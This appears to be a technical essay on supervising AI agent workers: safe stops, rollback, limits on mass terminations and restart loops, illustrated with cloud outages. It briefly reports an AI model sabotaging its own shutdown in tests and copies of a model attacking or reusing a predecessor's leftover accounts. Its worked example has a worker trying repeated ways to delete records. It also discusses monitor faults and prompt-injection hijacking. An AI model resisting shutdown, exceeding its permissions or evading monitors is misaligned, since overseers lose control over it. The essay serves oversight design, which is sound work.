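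STRATUS avoids this by treating a group of up to 20 commands as a transaction, which either succeeds as a whole or is fully undone. The system records the starting state and lets only one agent make changes at a time. After the commands have run, it compares the new severity with the old. If the service is worse off, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. STRATUS refuses any command it can't reverse, or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

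STRATUS fixed nine of 13 simulated faults when it undid its failed attempts before trying again. It fixed three when it retried without undoing them, and two when it had only one attempt. This was a small test on artificial faults, but the difference between nine and three suggests that failed attempts make later repairs harder, which is a reason to clean up after a stopped worker before starting another. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, also includes rollback among the practices with enough evidence to recommend for agents.

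Reversing a command is harder when its effects have left the system. Nobody can unsend an email, but a second action can sometimes make up for the first, as cancelling a flight makes up for booking it. Engineers call this compensation. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe a program they built that records every tool call and can match calls to the ones that compensate for them. If a worker has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, the program cancels both bookings. It works backwards through the log, so it undoes a step before undoing anything that step relied on.

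In the hardest test, a worker tried to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the first two then had to be cancelled. The program left stray bookings in one of three runs with one model and in all three with GPT-5.4. Workers that had to clean up by themselves failed every time with both models. The tests are too small to give a reliable success rate, but they show that a supervisor should check that a stopped worker's effects are gone rather than assume it.

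The program has a dangerous default, as Perera and colleagues acknowledge. If it can't find a compensating action, it assumes that the original call had no effects. A supervisor should make the opposite assumption and report the call to a person. It should also limit how much undoing it does. In a test without the usual limits, a rival system that repeatedly asked a language model for new plans carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations on a single task. (The researchers had to repair that system's code before they could run it, so its original version might have done better.)

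For most workers, a safe stop can follow this order:

1. Refuse new commands and new subagents, but let the current operation continue.
2. Finish that operation if it will end soon and is harmless. Otherwise undo it.
3. Stop the worker's subagents and background jobs.
4. Save the conversation, the files and a list of what is finished and unfinished.
5. Release any locks, once the data behind them is consistent.
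6. Revoke the worker's credentials.

The second step requires the log. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a design for agents that share resources, marks each action as incomplete until it has finished. After a stop, anything still marked incomplete needs attention. It also records which actions depend on which, so that when one fails, the system can notify the agents relying on its result.

Revoking credentials comes last in this list because the worker or its tools may need them to clean up. If an attacker controls the session, the supervisor should revoke them first. The clean-up then requires different credentials, so an organisation should give its supervisor or a separate clean-up program its own access in advance. Cancelling a password may leave existing connections open, which the supervisor has to close separately.

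### Reaching the subagents

When an agent has delegated parts of its task, the agents it delegated to need stopping too. In February 2026, the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published guidance on managing agents. According to Logan Kelly of Waxell, which sells shutdown software, the guidance recommends automatic emergency shutdowns when an agent crosses set limits, with manual shutdown as a last resort. Kelly cites an objection from a review on Stanford Law School's CodeX blog that shutting down a parent agent does not recall its child agents.

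Kelly has a product to sell, but features of current agent systems support the objection. In OpenAI's interface for building agents, a worker can run six subagents at once by default. OpenAI explains that these subagents inherit the worker's access to outside tools, including the credentials, and share its files. A subagent that kept running after the worker stopped could therefore keep changing the same files with the same access.

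To stop all of a worker's subagents, the supervisor needs a list of them. OpenAI's system reports each new subagent with an ID and lets an application look up which agent ran a given command. The supervisor should build its list from these records as the subagents start, because the worker's account of what it started could be incomplete or false. The list should include subagents started by other subagents, if the system allows them.

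The order matters here too. It is safer to remove the worker's ability to start subagents, then stop the subagents, then stop the worker. Stopping the subagents first may lead the worker to assume they failed and start replacements, while stopping the worker first may leave the subagents running with nothing to receive their results.

The stop should not depend on the worker passing on a message. Codex users can ask the main agent to stop one of its subagents, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, which is convenient when the main agent is trustworthy. If the main agent is under suspicion, the supervisor has to send the order directly to the software that runs the subagents. Kelly cites a 2025 study by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 tests. The model had no explicit instruction to allow the shutdown and is now old, but a stop that works without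 the worker's cooperation is still safer.

When only one subagent is at fault, stopping it alone preserves the others' work. But the others may already have read files it wrote, so the supervisor should find out which subagents did before letting them continue.

### A worker halfway through a database migration

Suppose a company asks a worker to move 200,000 customer records from an old table to a new one. The worker runs a script that copies 1,000 records at a time to the new table and deletes the originals after each batch. Until the move is complete, the company's application looks for customers in both tables. Auto mode blocks migrations on live databases by default, so the user has explicitly approved this one.

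The script has finished 120 batches and started on the next when the worker misreads a progress report and proposes to delete the old table, which holds the only copy of 80,000 records. The user approved a migration but said nothing about deleting the table at this point, so the supervisor blocks the command and explains why. If the worker then counts the remaining records and goes back to waiting for the script, the supervisor needs to do nothing more, and terminating the worker would have gained nothing.

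Suppose the worker instead proposes a command that empties the table, which would destroy the same records. The supervisor now withdraws the worker's permission to delete or empty whole tables. The script can continue because it only needs to delete individual rows. If the worker then tries to delete all the remaining rows, it has tried three ways to get the same result. The worker may still be honestly mistaken, but the supervisor should pause it, because removing its permission to delete rows would break the script.

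Stopping the script partway through a batch could leave some customers in both tables, and a change to one copy might not reach the other. A batch takes 20 seconds, so the supervisor lets the current one finish and then stops the script. There are now 121,000 records in the new table and 79,000 in the old.

The worker has also started two subagents. One is comparing the moved records with a backup without changing anything, so it can finish. The other is preparing to make the application look only in the new table. The supervisor has to stop that one before it makes the change, or 79,000 customers will seem to have disappeared. The supervisor then saves the worker's state, releases the lock on the old table and suspends the worker's access. It tells the person in charge that 121 batches are finished, 79 remain and the application still looks in both tables.

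If the supervisor had evidence that an attacker controlled the worker, it would revoke the worker's credentials and close its connections at once instead of waiting 20 seconds. If the script runs each batch as a database transaction, the database would then undo the unfinished batch automatically.

Customers have been using the application in the meantime, so restoring the old versions of all 121,000 records would erase any changes they had made. Continuing from batch 122 with a new worker is probably safer, once someone has checked the script.

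Running each batch as a transaction also lets the supervisor stop a worker when it is less sure that the worker is misbehaving. In an earlier example, terminating a worker midway through moving records would destroy $20,000 worth of them, and so would letting a misbehaving worker continue, so the probability of misbehavior had to be above 50% to justify a stop. If transactions reduce the loss from a false stop to $50 of delay, that threshold falls to about 0.25%.

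## Limiting how many workers can be stopped at once

Stopping one worker can make the next more likely to fail the same check, so a supervisor can bring down a whole service even when it chooses a suitable action for each worker. Engineers call this a cascade. To prevent it, many large services limit how many components an automatic system may remove at once, regardless of how many fail their health checks.

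### How one stop leads to the next

Amazon Web Services' Route 53 directs internet traffic to servers. *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* gives an example of a cascade. Three servers share the requests to an overloaded application. One fails its health check, so Route 53 stops sending it requests. The other two must then each handle 50% more requests, and they may fail as well.

How many workers a group can lose at once depends on its spare capacity. If N workers share a stream of work and each is busy for a fraction u of the time, the group can lose N(1 − u) of them before the rest are overloaded. A hundred workers that are busy 80% of the time can lose 20. At 95% they can lose only five, and stopping six would overload the other 94. If the supervisor treats slow replies as a sign that a worker is stuck, it could then mistake the overload for all 94 being stuck.

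Coding agents usually have separate tasks, so stopping one doesn't directly give the others more to do. But they often share an account with their model provider, which limits how much text the account can send per minute. Suppose a supervisor replaces 60 workers at once, and each replacement rereads 200,000 tokens of files. The replacements then submit 12 million tokens at about the same time. If that exceeds the limit, healthy workers also have to wait for replies, and a supervisor that watches for silence could mistake them for stuck ones.

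### The AWS outage of October 2025

During an AWS outage on 19 and 20 October 2025, automatic systems removed healthy equipment for several hours. The outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns names into the numerical addresses of servers.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) explains how the addresses disappeared. One program regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses to use, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the one in force.

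On 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through its list, another Enactor put a much newer plan into effect. The slow one then overwrote the newer plan for DynamoDB's main regional address with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date. Meanwhile, the faster Enactor had started a clean-up of very old plans, which deleted the plan now in use. At 11:48 PM Pacific time, DynamoDB's main regional address stopped pointing to any servers. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers restored the addresses by hand, finishing at 2:25 AM.

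The next failure was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. The software that manages EC2's physical servers holds a lease on each one and renews it every few minutes through a check that needs DynamoDB. During the outage, the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out, and the retries lengthened the queue. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managing machines, and had restored all the leases by 5:28 AM.

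Virtual machines already running kept running throughout, because an expired lease only blocked changes to them. Metere's supervisor for supercomputer jobs freezes a process when its lease expires, so a similar failure there could freeze every job at once.

EC2 could now start new machines, but a backlog delayed their network settings. The system that checks the health of AWS's load balancers, which spread requests across servers, brought new machines into service before their settings had arrived. As a result, some checks failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. A component that failed a check dropped out of DNS, then came back when it passed the next one.

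This alternation added to the load on the checking system and slowed it down. The delayed checks triggered an automatic failover, which moves traffic out of an entire availability zone (one of several separate groups of data centres in a region). The failover removed still more capacity, and some applications no longer had enough for their traffic.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers disabled automatic failover, which let all healthy equipment return to service and ended the connection errors. They turned failover back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

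The failed checks had worse effects on Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. From 7:04 AM, they caused machines used by Lambda's internal systems to be terminated. EC2 was still having trouble starting new ones, so Lambda ran short and AWS had to hold back some customers' work. Disabling failover could return load balancers to DNS but could not restore terminated machines, so Lambda did not have enough capacity again until 11:27 AM, almost two hours after engineers had disabled it.

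Redshift, a data analysis service, took even longer to recover. Its automation tries to replace any machine whose credentials expire. It began replacements that EC2 could not supply, which left some customers' systems unusable until 4:05 AM on 21 October. A supervisor should therefore confirm that a replacement is ready before terminating a worker that is still of some use.

AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover, but does not give the number. A limit on each load balancer doesn't cap the total, since many could each remove the permitted amount during the same fault.

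### Repairs that spread the fault on Azure

On 29 February 2012, Microsoft's cloud service, then called Windows Azure, had an outage in which the automatic repair system spread a fault from server to server. Azure grouped its servers into clusters of about 1,000, each with its own controlling software. If this software marked a server as faulty, it recreated that server's virtual machines on healthy servers, a process Microsoft called "service healing".

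Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) traces the outage to a program that ran inside each virtual machine. When a new virtual machine started, this program created a security certificate valid for one year. It calculated the expiry date by adding one to the year, which on 29 February 2012 gave 29 February 2013, a date that does not exist. The program failed to create the certificate and shut down.

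The server waited 25 minutes for a signal from the program, then restarted the virtual machine. After three such timeouts in a row, if no customer code had yet run on the virtual machine, the server treated this as a hardware fault and reported itself as faulty. The controller then recreated its virtual machines elsewhere. Each one was new, so it failed in the same way, and 75 minutes later another healthy server reported itself as faulty.

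The three timeouts showed that the virtual machine could not start, but they did not show why.

A limit on the number of faulty servers kept the fault from disabling whole clusters. When a cluster reached it, the controller stopped service healing and software updates and left the cluster to human operators. The bug took effect at 4:00 PM Pacific time on 28 February, which was midnight in the servers' time zone. The clusters in the middle of an update were creating many virtual machines, and they reached the limit at 5:15 PM, exactly three timeouts later. Developers identified the bug at 6:38 PM. Most applications that ran on several virtual machines stayed available, with somewhat less capacity.

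An AI supervisor could spread a fault in the same way. Suppose a task includes a damaged file that crashes any worker that opens it. If the supervisor attributes the crash to the worker, it will give the task to another worker, which will also crash. A supervisor should count failures by task as well as by worker, and set a task aside once it has crashed two workers.

### Google's disk-erasing automation

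Google keeps racks of machines around the world to store content close to its users. When it retires a rack, an automatic process erases all the disks. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a case in which this process erased one rack but failed at a later step, so engineers ran it again. The process first listed the active machines in the rack. None were left, so the list was empty, and the next program treated an empty list as an instruction to apply no filter. It selected every machine of that kind in the world, and the process erased them all within minutes.

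According to Google's *Emergency Response*, the engineers on duty first received an alert about a single small site and followed the normal procedure of sending its traffic elsewhere. Alerts soon came from similar sites everywhere, and the engineers disabled all their team's automation. By then it was probably too late to save many disks. A person is unlikely to react in time to stop a process that needs only minutes, so the limit on how many workers can be stopped at once has to be automatic.

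Google's users noticed little more than slower responses, because the company's larger sites ran on a different system and could carry the full load. According to one of Google's accounts, reinstalling the machines took two days. According to the other, most of the capacity was back within three days. Recovery was slow partly because the installation system could not set up thousands of machines at once.

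The bug did so much damage partly because, as Google acknowledges, the limits on the process's speed were too loose. Three years later, a similar incident took some of these racks out of service, but it was much smaller and slower because of the changes Google had made after the first one.

When machines are set up the same way, one wrong inference can also cause a mass deletion, even without a bug in a list. In another case that Google recounts, engineers had left the first disk unused in every machine of a large storage cluster. A year later, an automatic process treated machines with an unused first disk as empty and wiped the entire cluster. Google had other copies of the data. AI workers that share a model and a set of instructions are at least as uniform as those machines, so a rule that is wrong about one of them will often be wrong about many.

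### A separate program that enforces the limits

Google decided it was easier to restrain its automation than to fix every program that could misuse it. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a central service that does this. Before an automatic system acts on a machine, it sends the service the machine's name and the intended action. The service replies yes or no, with a reason.

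One of the example rules allows automation to retire at most 1% of a datacentre's load balancers per hour. Another allows at most 5% of a datacentre's content machines to be rebooting at the same time. A different type of rule blocks further operations of a kind that has recently caused damage. This type would suit a supervisor well. If users have reversed several of the supervisor's last ten terminations, it should stop terminating workers until someone finds out why.

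The central service has to be separate from the programs it restrains. At Google, the program that misread the list also issued the order to erase, so any limit that relied on the same list could have failed too. A separate service can also count the workers stopped by all supervisors combined. If five supervisors may each stop 10% of the same workers, together they can stop half of them without any supervisor exceeding its own limit.

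A rate limit gives people time to respond, but it doesn't stop an automatic process from eventually removing everything. At 1% per hour, that would take a little over four days. Microsoft's developers identified the bug 83 minutes after the first clusters reached their limit, and AWS's engineers disabled failover two hours and 44 minutes after detecting the false health checks. If an organisation needs three hours to respond and can tolerate losing six of its 100 workers, the supervisor should terminate no more than two an hour. The limit has to be lower if nobody will look until morning.

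### Standard limits and their defaults

Most engineers don't have to build these limits, because common software includes them. Envoy, a program that passes requests to the copies of a service, temporarily removes a copy after five consecutive errors, as *Outlier detection (proto)* documents. *Panic threshold* covers what Envoy does when too few healthy copies remain. When a machine (called a node) stops responding, Kubernetes evicts the programs on it, and *Nodes* gives the limits on these evictions. The table shows the current defaults.

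| System | Condition | Limit or response |
|---|---|---|
| Envoy | A copy keeps returning errors | Remove at most 10% of copies |
| Envoy | Fewer than 50% of copies are available | Ignore health; send requests to all copies or to none |
| Kubernetes | A node has been unreachable for five minutes | Evict from at most one node every 10 seconds |
| Kubernetes | At least 55% of nodes in a zone are unhealthy | One node every 100 seconds, or none in clusters of 50 nodes or fewer |
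| Kubernetes | Every node in the cluster is unhealthy | No evictions |
| Route 53 | Every address is unhealthy | Treat them all as healthy |
| AWS load balancers | No healthy server is left | Send requests to all servers |

If 60 of 100 nodes in one zone stopped responding, Kubernetes would take 100 minutes to evict the programs from those 60, instead of ten minutes at its normal rate of one node every ten seconds. Reddit's autoscaler terminated its healthy servers in 16 seconds. Even at Kubernetes' normal rate, it could have removed only one or two in that time, though it would still have removed the rest later unless someone had noticed first.

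The percentages don't suit some groups. Envoy's 10% limit prevents an overload only if the copies are normally less than 90% busy. In a group of five, 10% is less than one copy, so Envoy would presumably remove none unless the operator turns on a setting that always allows one removal. An organisation with eight workers should set its limit as a whole number, such as one termination at a time.

How the limit groups workers can also matter. A limit of ten terminations among 100 workers would still let a supervisor end an entire team of ten, much as Gas Town's Deacon ended whole crews. Kubernetes applies its 55% rule to each zone separately, and a supervisor could likewise apply a separate limit to each team.

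It can be reasonable to keep using servers that have all failed their checks. Cui, in *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus #6*, summarises the reasoning of David Yanacek, an engineer at AWS. If one server fails alone, as it would with a corrupt disk, automation should stop sending it requests. If every server fails at once, the cause may be something they share, such as a database they all check, and many of them may still be able to answer requests. If they are all broken, sending them requests loses little.

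Amazon still has doubts about this approach, known as failing open, because it is hard to test and cannot distinguish a real failure of every server from a false alarm. Where a system has no built-in limit, Yanacek advises setting a threshold at which automation stops and people take over.

An AI supervisor can follow this advice for stuck workers. If all 100 appear to have hung, it should leave them running and check its own connection. But it should not approve dangerous commands by default when its review process breaks down. A faulty server left in service returns some errors, while approving every command could allow a database to be deleted.

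### What sixty flags in one minute mean

Suppose a supervisor watches 100 workers and flags 60 of them for misconduct within a minute. The flags almost certainly have a common cause, either a fault in the monitoring or something that has made the workers misbehave together. Even if each healthy worker had a 10% chance of a false flag every minute, the chance of 60 or more independent flags would be less than 1 in 10^33.

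The likelihood of each cause depends first on how often it occurs. Suppose monitoring faults falsely flag many workers at once four times a year, and real mass misbehaviour happens once every two years. A monitoring fault is then eight times as likely, and the probability of real misbehaviour is about 11%.

How quickly the flags arrive also helps distinguish a monitoring fault from real misbehaviour. A bad update to the monitor can affect all its verdicts at once, whereas workers usually come across a malicious web page at different times. Suppose this many workers would be flagged within a minute in half of monitoring faults, but in only a tenth of real incidents. Flags arriving that quickly would raise the odds in favour of a monitoring fault from 8:1 to 40:1 and lower the probability of real misbehaviour to about 2.4%.

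These rates are invented for illustration, and an organisation should replace them with figures from its own log. If the supervisor judged each flag separately and treated it as 17% likely to be right, as in the earlier example, it would expect about ten of the 60 workers to be misbehaving. But probably either none of them are or nearly all of them are.

The supervisor can use the costs from the earlier example to decide what to do at 2.4%. Pausing a healthy worker cost $10, terminating one cost $300, and a misbehaving worker did $2,000 of damage unless the supervisor acted.

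| Action on all 60 workers | Expected harm averted | Expected loss from false stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | $2,600 | $590 |
| Terminate | $2,900 | $17,600 |

Pausing all 60 is worthwhile even though the flags are probably false. Terminating them would be a serious mistake.

While the workers wait, the supervisor can look at what they have in common. If they are exactly the 60 that opened a certain web page, this strongly suggests that the page has hijacked them. Suppose the pattern is 50 times as likely with a malicious page as with a faulty monitor. The probability of real misbehaviour then rises from 2.4% to about 56%, just below the 59% at which terminating becomes better than pausing. If the 60 are instead the ones whose monitor received an update that morning, the update is probably the cause.

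Dummy workers that are known to be healthy can often show whether the real workers are misbehaving or the monitor is faulty, but one dummy is not enough. In this example, a faulty monitor flags a healthy worker 60% of the time, so it has a 40% chance of leaving a single dummy unflagged. If that dummy is unflagged, the probability of real misbehaviour rises from 2.4% to only about 6%. If there are ten dummies and none is flagged, the probability rises above 99%, because a faulty monitor would leave all ten unflagged only about once in 10,000 times. As before, the dummies must use the same connections as the real workers, and here the same copies of the monitor must also check both.

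### When copies of a model misbehave together

Engineers set the standard limits for servers, and some people would object that AI workers are different. A hundred workers may all be copies of one model with the same instructions, so if they read the same malicious text, they may all obey it. A limit of ten stops would then leave the other ninety running.

There is some evidence that copies of the same model can misbehave together. Mythos 5 attacked in every sample of one set of replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, and in the UK AISI incident later workers used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. But Anthropic's first review found only six harmful runs among 141,006, which suggests that a shared model doesn't make mass misbehaviour common. The copies generally need a shared trigger as well.

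The objection succeeds against a single limit that covers every action. If malicious text has hijacked 60 workers and the supervisor can act on only ten, the other 50 could do $100,000 of damage at $2,000 each. An attacker who knew about the limit would have a reason to hijack as many workers as possible at once. Failing open would be worse, because once the supervisor had flagged every worker, none of them would be stopped.

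Removing all limits would create the opposite weakness, because an attacker could plant text that is harmless to the workers but makes the supervisor flag them, and the organisation would destroy its own work. Terminating 100 healthy workers at $300 each would waste $30,000.

Each action should have its own limit. The supervisor should be able to pause many workers at once but terminate only a few, because it can quickly reverse a mistaken pause. Stopping all workers should require a separate control that a person operates. The table gives possible limits for 100 workers.

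| Action | Limit on the supervisor | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Hold irreversible commands | None | Alert a person if it affects more than ten workers |
| Pause workers with separate tasks | None | Alert a person after ten pauses |
| Pause workers that serve customers | The group's spare capacity | Beyond that, hold only their irreversible commands |
| Terminate | Two an hour | Beyond that, pause and ask a person |
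| Stop every worker and its background jobs | Not permitted | A person uses a separate control |

Workers that serve customers need their own limit because pausing too many of them causes an outage. If 100 workers are busy 80% of the time, the first 20 pauses might cost $10 each. After that, customers go unserved, and each further pause might cost $500. Under the earlier formula, the probability of misbehaviour needed to justify a pause then rises from 0.55% to about 22%. If that probability is 2.4%, the supervisor should pause no more than 20 workers. It can still hold the other workers' irreversible commands while they keep answering questions.

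Resuming all the workers at once could cause a second failure. After the AWS outage, the lease software collapsed because it tried to renew every lease at the same time. If 60 workers resume in the same second, they may exceed their model provider's limit and appear to hang. The supervisor should resume a few at a time and check that they are working normally before resuming more.

### Stopping everything, including the supervisor

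In all three outages, engineers contained the damage by turning off automation. At AWS, they disabled automatic failover, and later disabled the DNS automation worldwide until they could fix it. At Google, they disabled all of their team's automation. Microsoft blocked customers everywhere from creating or changing applications, which it had never done before. Existing applications kept running.

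A person therefore needs two emergency controls. The first stops all the workers, in case they are misbehaving together. The second stops the supervisor but leaves the workers running, in case the supervisor is at fault. With only the first, someone who discovered that the supervisor was terminating healthy workers would have to stop the remaining workers to protect them. Perot and Schulman also include an emergency button for Google's limiting service, because a mistake in the service's settings could block work that should continue.

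Both controls must work when the systems around them have failed. In another incident that Google describes, a faulty configuration change made nearly all the company's outward-facing systems crash repeatedly, along with many of its engineers' troubleshooting tools. Some engineers went to secure rooms with a backup connection. The controls for AI workers should not depend on the supervisor, its network or the model provider either. A shutdown command that depends on a failing connection can go wrong, as it did when GitHub's paired fileservers cut each other's power over a faulty network.

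People can also cause a cascade, especially when they hurry. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a YouTube outage in which engineers caused a cascading failure by trying a risky way of shedding load. It recommends taking larger risks only in more severe outages.

Microsoft made a similar mistake while repairing Azure. Seven clusters had barely started a software update when the date bug struck, and engineers prepared a special fix for them. They tested it on one server, where the virtual machines started and seemed healthy, but did not test the network connection. Updates normally move through a cluster in stages over many hours, but the engineers sent this fix to every server in the seven clusters at once. It contained an incompatible network component, and at 2:47 AM it disconnected every virtual machine in those clusters, including those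 that had been working.

An override should therefore lift only the limits that block the needed action, and only for a short time. In Perot and Schulman's design, an engineer can force an approval or change a limit for particular machines or actions, but the override expires automatically. A person with the emergency controls should likewise be able to pause every worker at once, while repairs and restarts still happen in stages.

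## Preventing repeated stops and restarts

Even with a limit on how many workers it can stop at once, a supervisor can stop the same worker repeatedly. Engineers call this flapping, meaning rapid alternation between stopping a component and returning it to service. Flapping can sustain itself because a component that has just restarted often performs worse than before, which makes it more likely to fail the check that stopped it. AWS's load balancers flapped in October 2025, as did GitHub's main database in 2012.

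### GitHub's outages of September 2012

In August 2012, GitHub moved its main database to a group of three servers. The active server handled most of the site's queries, with another as its standby. Management software checked the active server's health and, if it failed, gave the active role to another server.

*GitHub availability this week* reports that on Monday 10 September, engineers were changing the structure of GitHub's database. This put an unusually heavy load on the active server, which failed its health check. The software moved the active role to a second server and stopped the database program on the first.

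The second server's cache was cold (it held little of the data the site needed), so the server was slow until the cache filled. Under the whole site's traffic, it soon failed the health check too, and the software moved the role back to the first server. Stopping that server's database had presumably emptied its cache as well. An engineer then put the software into maintenance mode, which turned off all health checks and automatic moves, and the site slowly recovered as the cache filled.

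Neither move could have helped. The trouble was the load, and the load followed the active role from server to server.

On Tuesday morning, a developer noticed that the standby was returning wrong results. Its data was out of date because maintenance mode had also blocked the steps that would have made it copy from the right server. The engineer turned maintenance mode off to let the software correct this, and the software crashed. The servers split into two groups, a pair and a single server, and each group ignored most of the other's messages. GitHub had configured them to act only when a majority agreed, but both groups tried to choose an active server anyway. At 8:19 AM the single server, which had the old data, took the active role.

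Engineers cut its power at 8:26 AM, which took the whole site down. During those seven minutes, some events appeared on the wrong users' dashboards, and people without permission could open 16 private repositories. The two outages together caused an hour and 46 minutes of downtime and another hour of poor performance.

Turning the automation off had been sensible, but the system changed while it was off, which made it dangerous to turn back on. A supervisor that has been off for a day has a similar problem because its records of the workers are a day old. Before it is allowed to stop anything again, someone should compare its proposed actions with what is actually running.

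GitHub blamed the automatic moves for both outages. It wrote that if anyone on the operations team had been asked whether to make them, "the answer would have been a resounding no." From then on, only staff could start a move of the main database. In *Automated Database Failover Is Weird but not Evil*, a reply on Planet MySQL, someone who had worked on the problem for several years objected that people woken at 3:30 a.m. also make serious mistakes.

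GitHub later returned to automatic moves using a tool called orchestrator, which makes only one automatic move per group of databases in a set period (GitHub, 2016). *"MySQL High Availability tools" followup, the missing piece* (2017), a post by one of the tool's developers, gives GitHub's period as one hour. The block on further automatic moves ends early if a person or a program acknowledges the first move, and a person can force another move at any time. In 2012, this rule would have kept the active role on the second server long enough for its cache to fill.

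### Why a restarted worker may do worse

Unless a restarted AI worker can reload saved notes, it has to read the files again before it can do anything useful. It may also repeat commands that have already failed, or mistake its own half-finished changes for somebody else's errors.

Suppose a supervisor terminates any worker that makes no visible progress for 10 minutes, and a replacement needs 12 minutes of reading before it can start the task. The supervisor will terminate every replacement before it finishes reading, even if the original worker got stuck only through bad luck.

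The replacement also meets the same obstacle, which may be temporary, such as a brief outage at the model provider, or permanent, such as an impossible task. Suppose that after one failure the supervisor considers both equally likely, and that a replacement would fail 20% of the time if the obstacle were temporary. The probability that the obstacle is permanent rises to 83% if the first replacement fails, and to 96% if the second fails too. A third replacement is therefore unlikely to be worth starting unless somebody changes the task first.

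These figures are illustrative, and there is little published evidence on how often agents get into restart loops. The remedies below come mostly from ordinary software, so their default settings need adjusting for workers that take minutes to fail and cost money to restart.

### Separate thresholds for stopping and restoring

Suppose a supervisor pauses a worker whenever its suspicion of the worker rises above 10% and resumes the worker whenever suspicion falls below 10%. If suspicion drifts between 9% and 11%, the supervisor will repeatedly pause and resume the worker. Resuming only when suspicion falls below 5% would prevent this.

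Load balancers do the same with counts of health checks. AWS's *Health checks for your target groups* describes separate settings for how many failures in a row remove a server and how many passes in a row restore it. By default, the load balancer checks every 30 seconds and requires five passes in a row to restore a server, according to AWS's *Optimize load balancer health check parameters for Amazon ECS*. Kubernetes instead requires more failures to cut off a program's traffic (three) than successes to restore it (one).

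Requiring five passes in a row delays a healthy server only slightly. A server that passes 99% of its checks will need just over five checks on average, or about two and a half minutes. A server that passes half of its checks at random will need 62 on average, or 31 minutes.

Passing checks while idle doesn't prove that a server can handle traffic, though. GitHub's second server was healthy until it received the site's queries. A paused worker provides even less evidence because it does nothing. If the supervisor paused it on suspicion of misconduct, waiting won't show whether it is safe to resume, so the rule must specify what evidence would justify resuming it, such as the user's confirmation that they wanted the action.

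A supervisor can also measure flapping directly. Nagios, a program that monitors servers, keeps the results of the last 21 checks, which allow at most 20 changes of state. Seven changes give a score of 7/20, or 35%, but Nagios gives recent changes more weight, which lowers the score to about 31% in its example. It marks a server as flapping when the score reaches a high threshold and stops when the score falls below a lower one. While a server is flapping, Nagios doesn't send alerts about individual failures and recoveries. The developer found no established method to copy and chose one that seemed reasonable, so the number 21 is arbitrary. An AI supervisor could use the same score to decide when to stop restarting a worker and ask for help.

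### A grace period after each restart

By default, Kubernetes begins checking a program as soon as it launches, so a program that takes more than about half a minute to start could keep restarting forever and never become ready.

Kubernetes addresses this with a startup probe, a separate check that delays the others until the program has started. The maximum time allowed for startup is the number of permitted failures multiplied by the interval between checks. In the documentation's example, 30 failures at ten-second intervals give the program up to five minutes. The normal checks begin as soon as the startup probe succeeds, even if that takes only 20 seconds.

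An AI worker could count as successfully started once it produces its first new result, such as a test that now passes. If replacements usually need 12 minutes to reach that point, the supervisor might allow a grace period of 25 minutes. The grace period should suspend only the checks for stuck workers. A new worker can delete a database in its first minute, so the supervisor has to review its commands from the start.

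### Delays that grow with each failure

When a program keeps crashing, Kubernetes waits longer before each restart. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* gives the current defaults. After the first crash, it restarts the program immediately. The delay before each later restart, in seconds, is then

min(10 × 2^(n − 1), 300),

where n is 1 for the first delayed restart, 2 for the next, and so on. The delays are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and then five minutes each time. A program that crashes as soon as it starts will restart about 16 times in the first hour, compared with about 360 times if the delay stayed at ten seconds.

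Kubernetes waits longer each time it restarts a program that keeps crashing, but it resets this delay once the program has run for ten minutes without trouble. The reset would defeat the delay's purpose for many AI workers. If a worker crashed at an impossible step 12 minutes after each start, Kubernetes would restart it immediately every time, about 50 times between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. At $20 an hour, the worker would waste $200. The supervisor should reset the delay only when a worker gets past the point where it last failed.

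Some Kubernetes developers argue in *Configure the max CrashLoopBackOff delay* that the five-minute delay and the ten-minute reset are too conservative, especially for programs that normally run for less than ten minutes. Operators can now lower the maximum delay to as little as one second. An experimental option starts the delay at one second and lets it grow to at most 60. Short delays make sense for a program that takes almost no work to restart, but less sense for a worker that has to reread 200,000 tokens of files.

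Increasing the delay after each restart helps most when the cause of the failure will go away by itself. It gives a model provider time to recover and keeps restarting workers from overloading it again. When the cause is permanent, the restarts still waste resources, only more slowly.

### A limit on restarts, and who hears about it

In Erlang, a programming language designed for telephone systems, a supervisor is ordinary code that starts other processes and restarts them when they fail. Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour* explains that if more than a set number of restarts occur within a set period (by default, one restart in five seconds), the supervisor terminates all the processes under it and then itself. The supervisor one level up then either restarts it or terminates too, so a problem that restarts can't fix passes to higher levels until something resolves it.

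The maximum number of restarts sets how large a burst the supervisor tolerates, and that number divided by the period gives the rate it tolerates indefinitely. Five restarts in 30 seconds and one in six seconds allow the same long-run rate, but only the first setting allows two quick attempts in a row. With a limit of ten restarts in one second, a supervisor could restart a broken process ten times a second forever. With a limit of five restarts in an hour, a burst of five would make the supervisor give up if an unrelated crash happened 50 minutes later.

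An AI worker that takes 12 minutes to fail would never reach Erlang's default limit, which only counts restarts within five seconds of each other. If a supervisor allows R restarts and the worker fails every c minutes, the restart that exceeds the limit comes R × c minutes after the first, so the supervisor must count restarts over a longer period than that. With three restarts allowed and a failure every 12 minutes, the period must be longer than 36 minutes, and two hours would leave room for slower failures.

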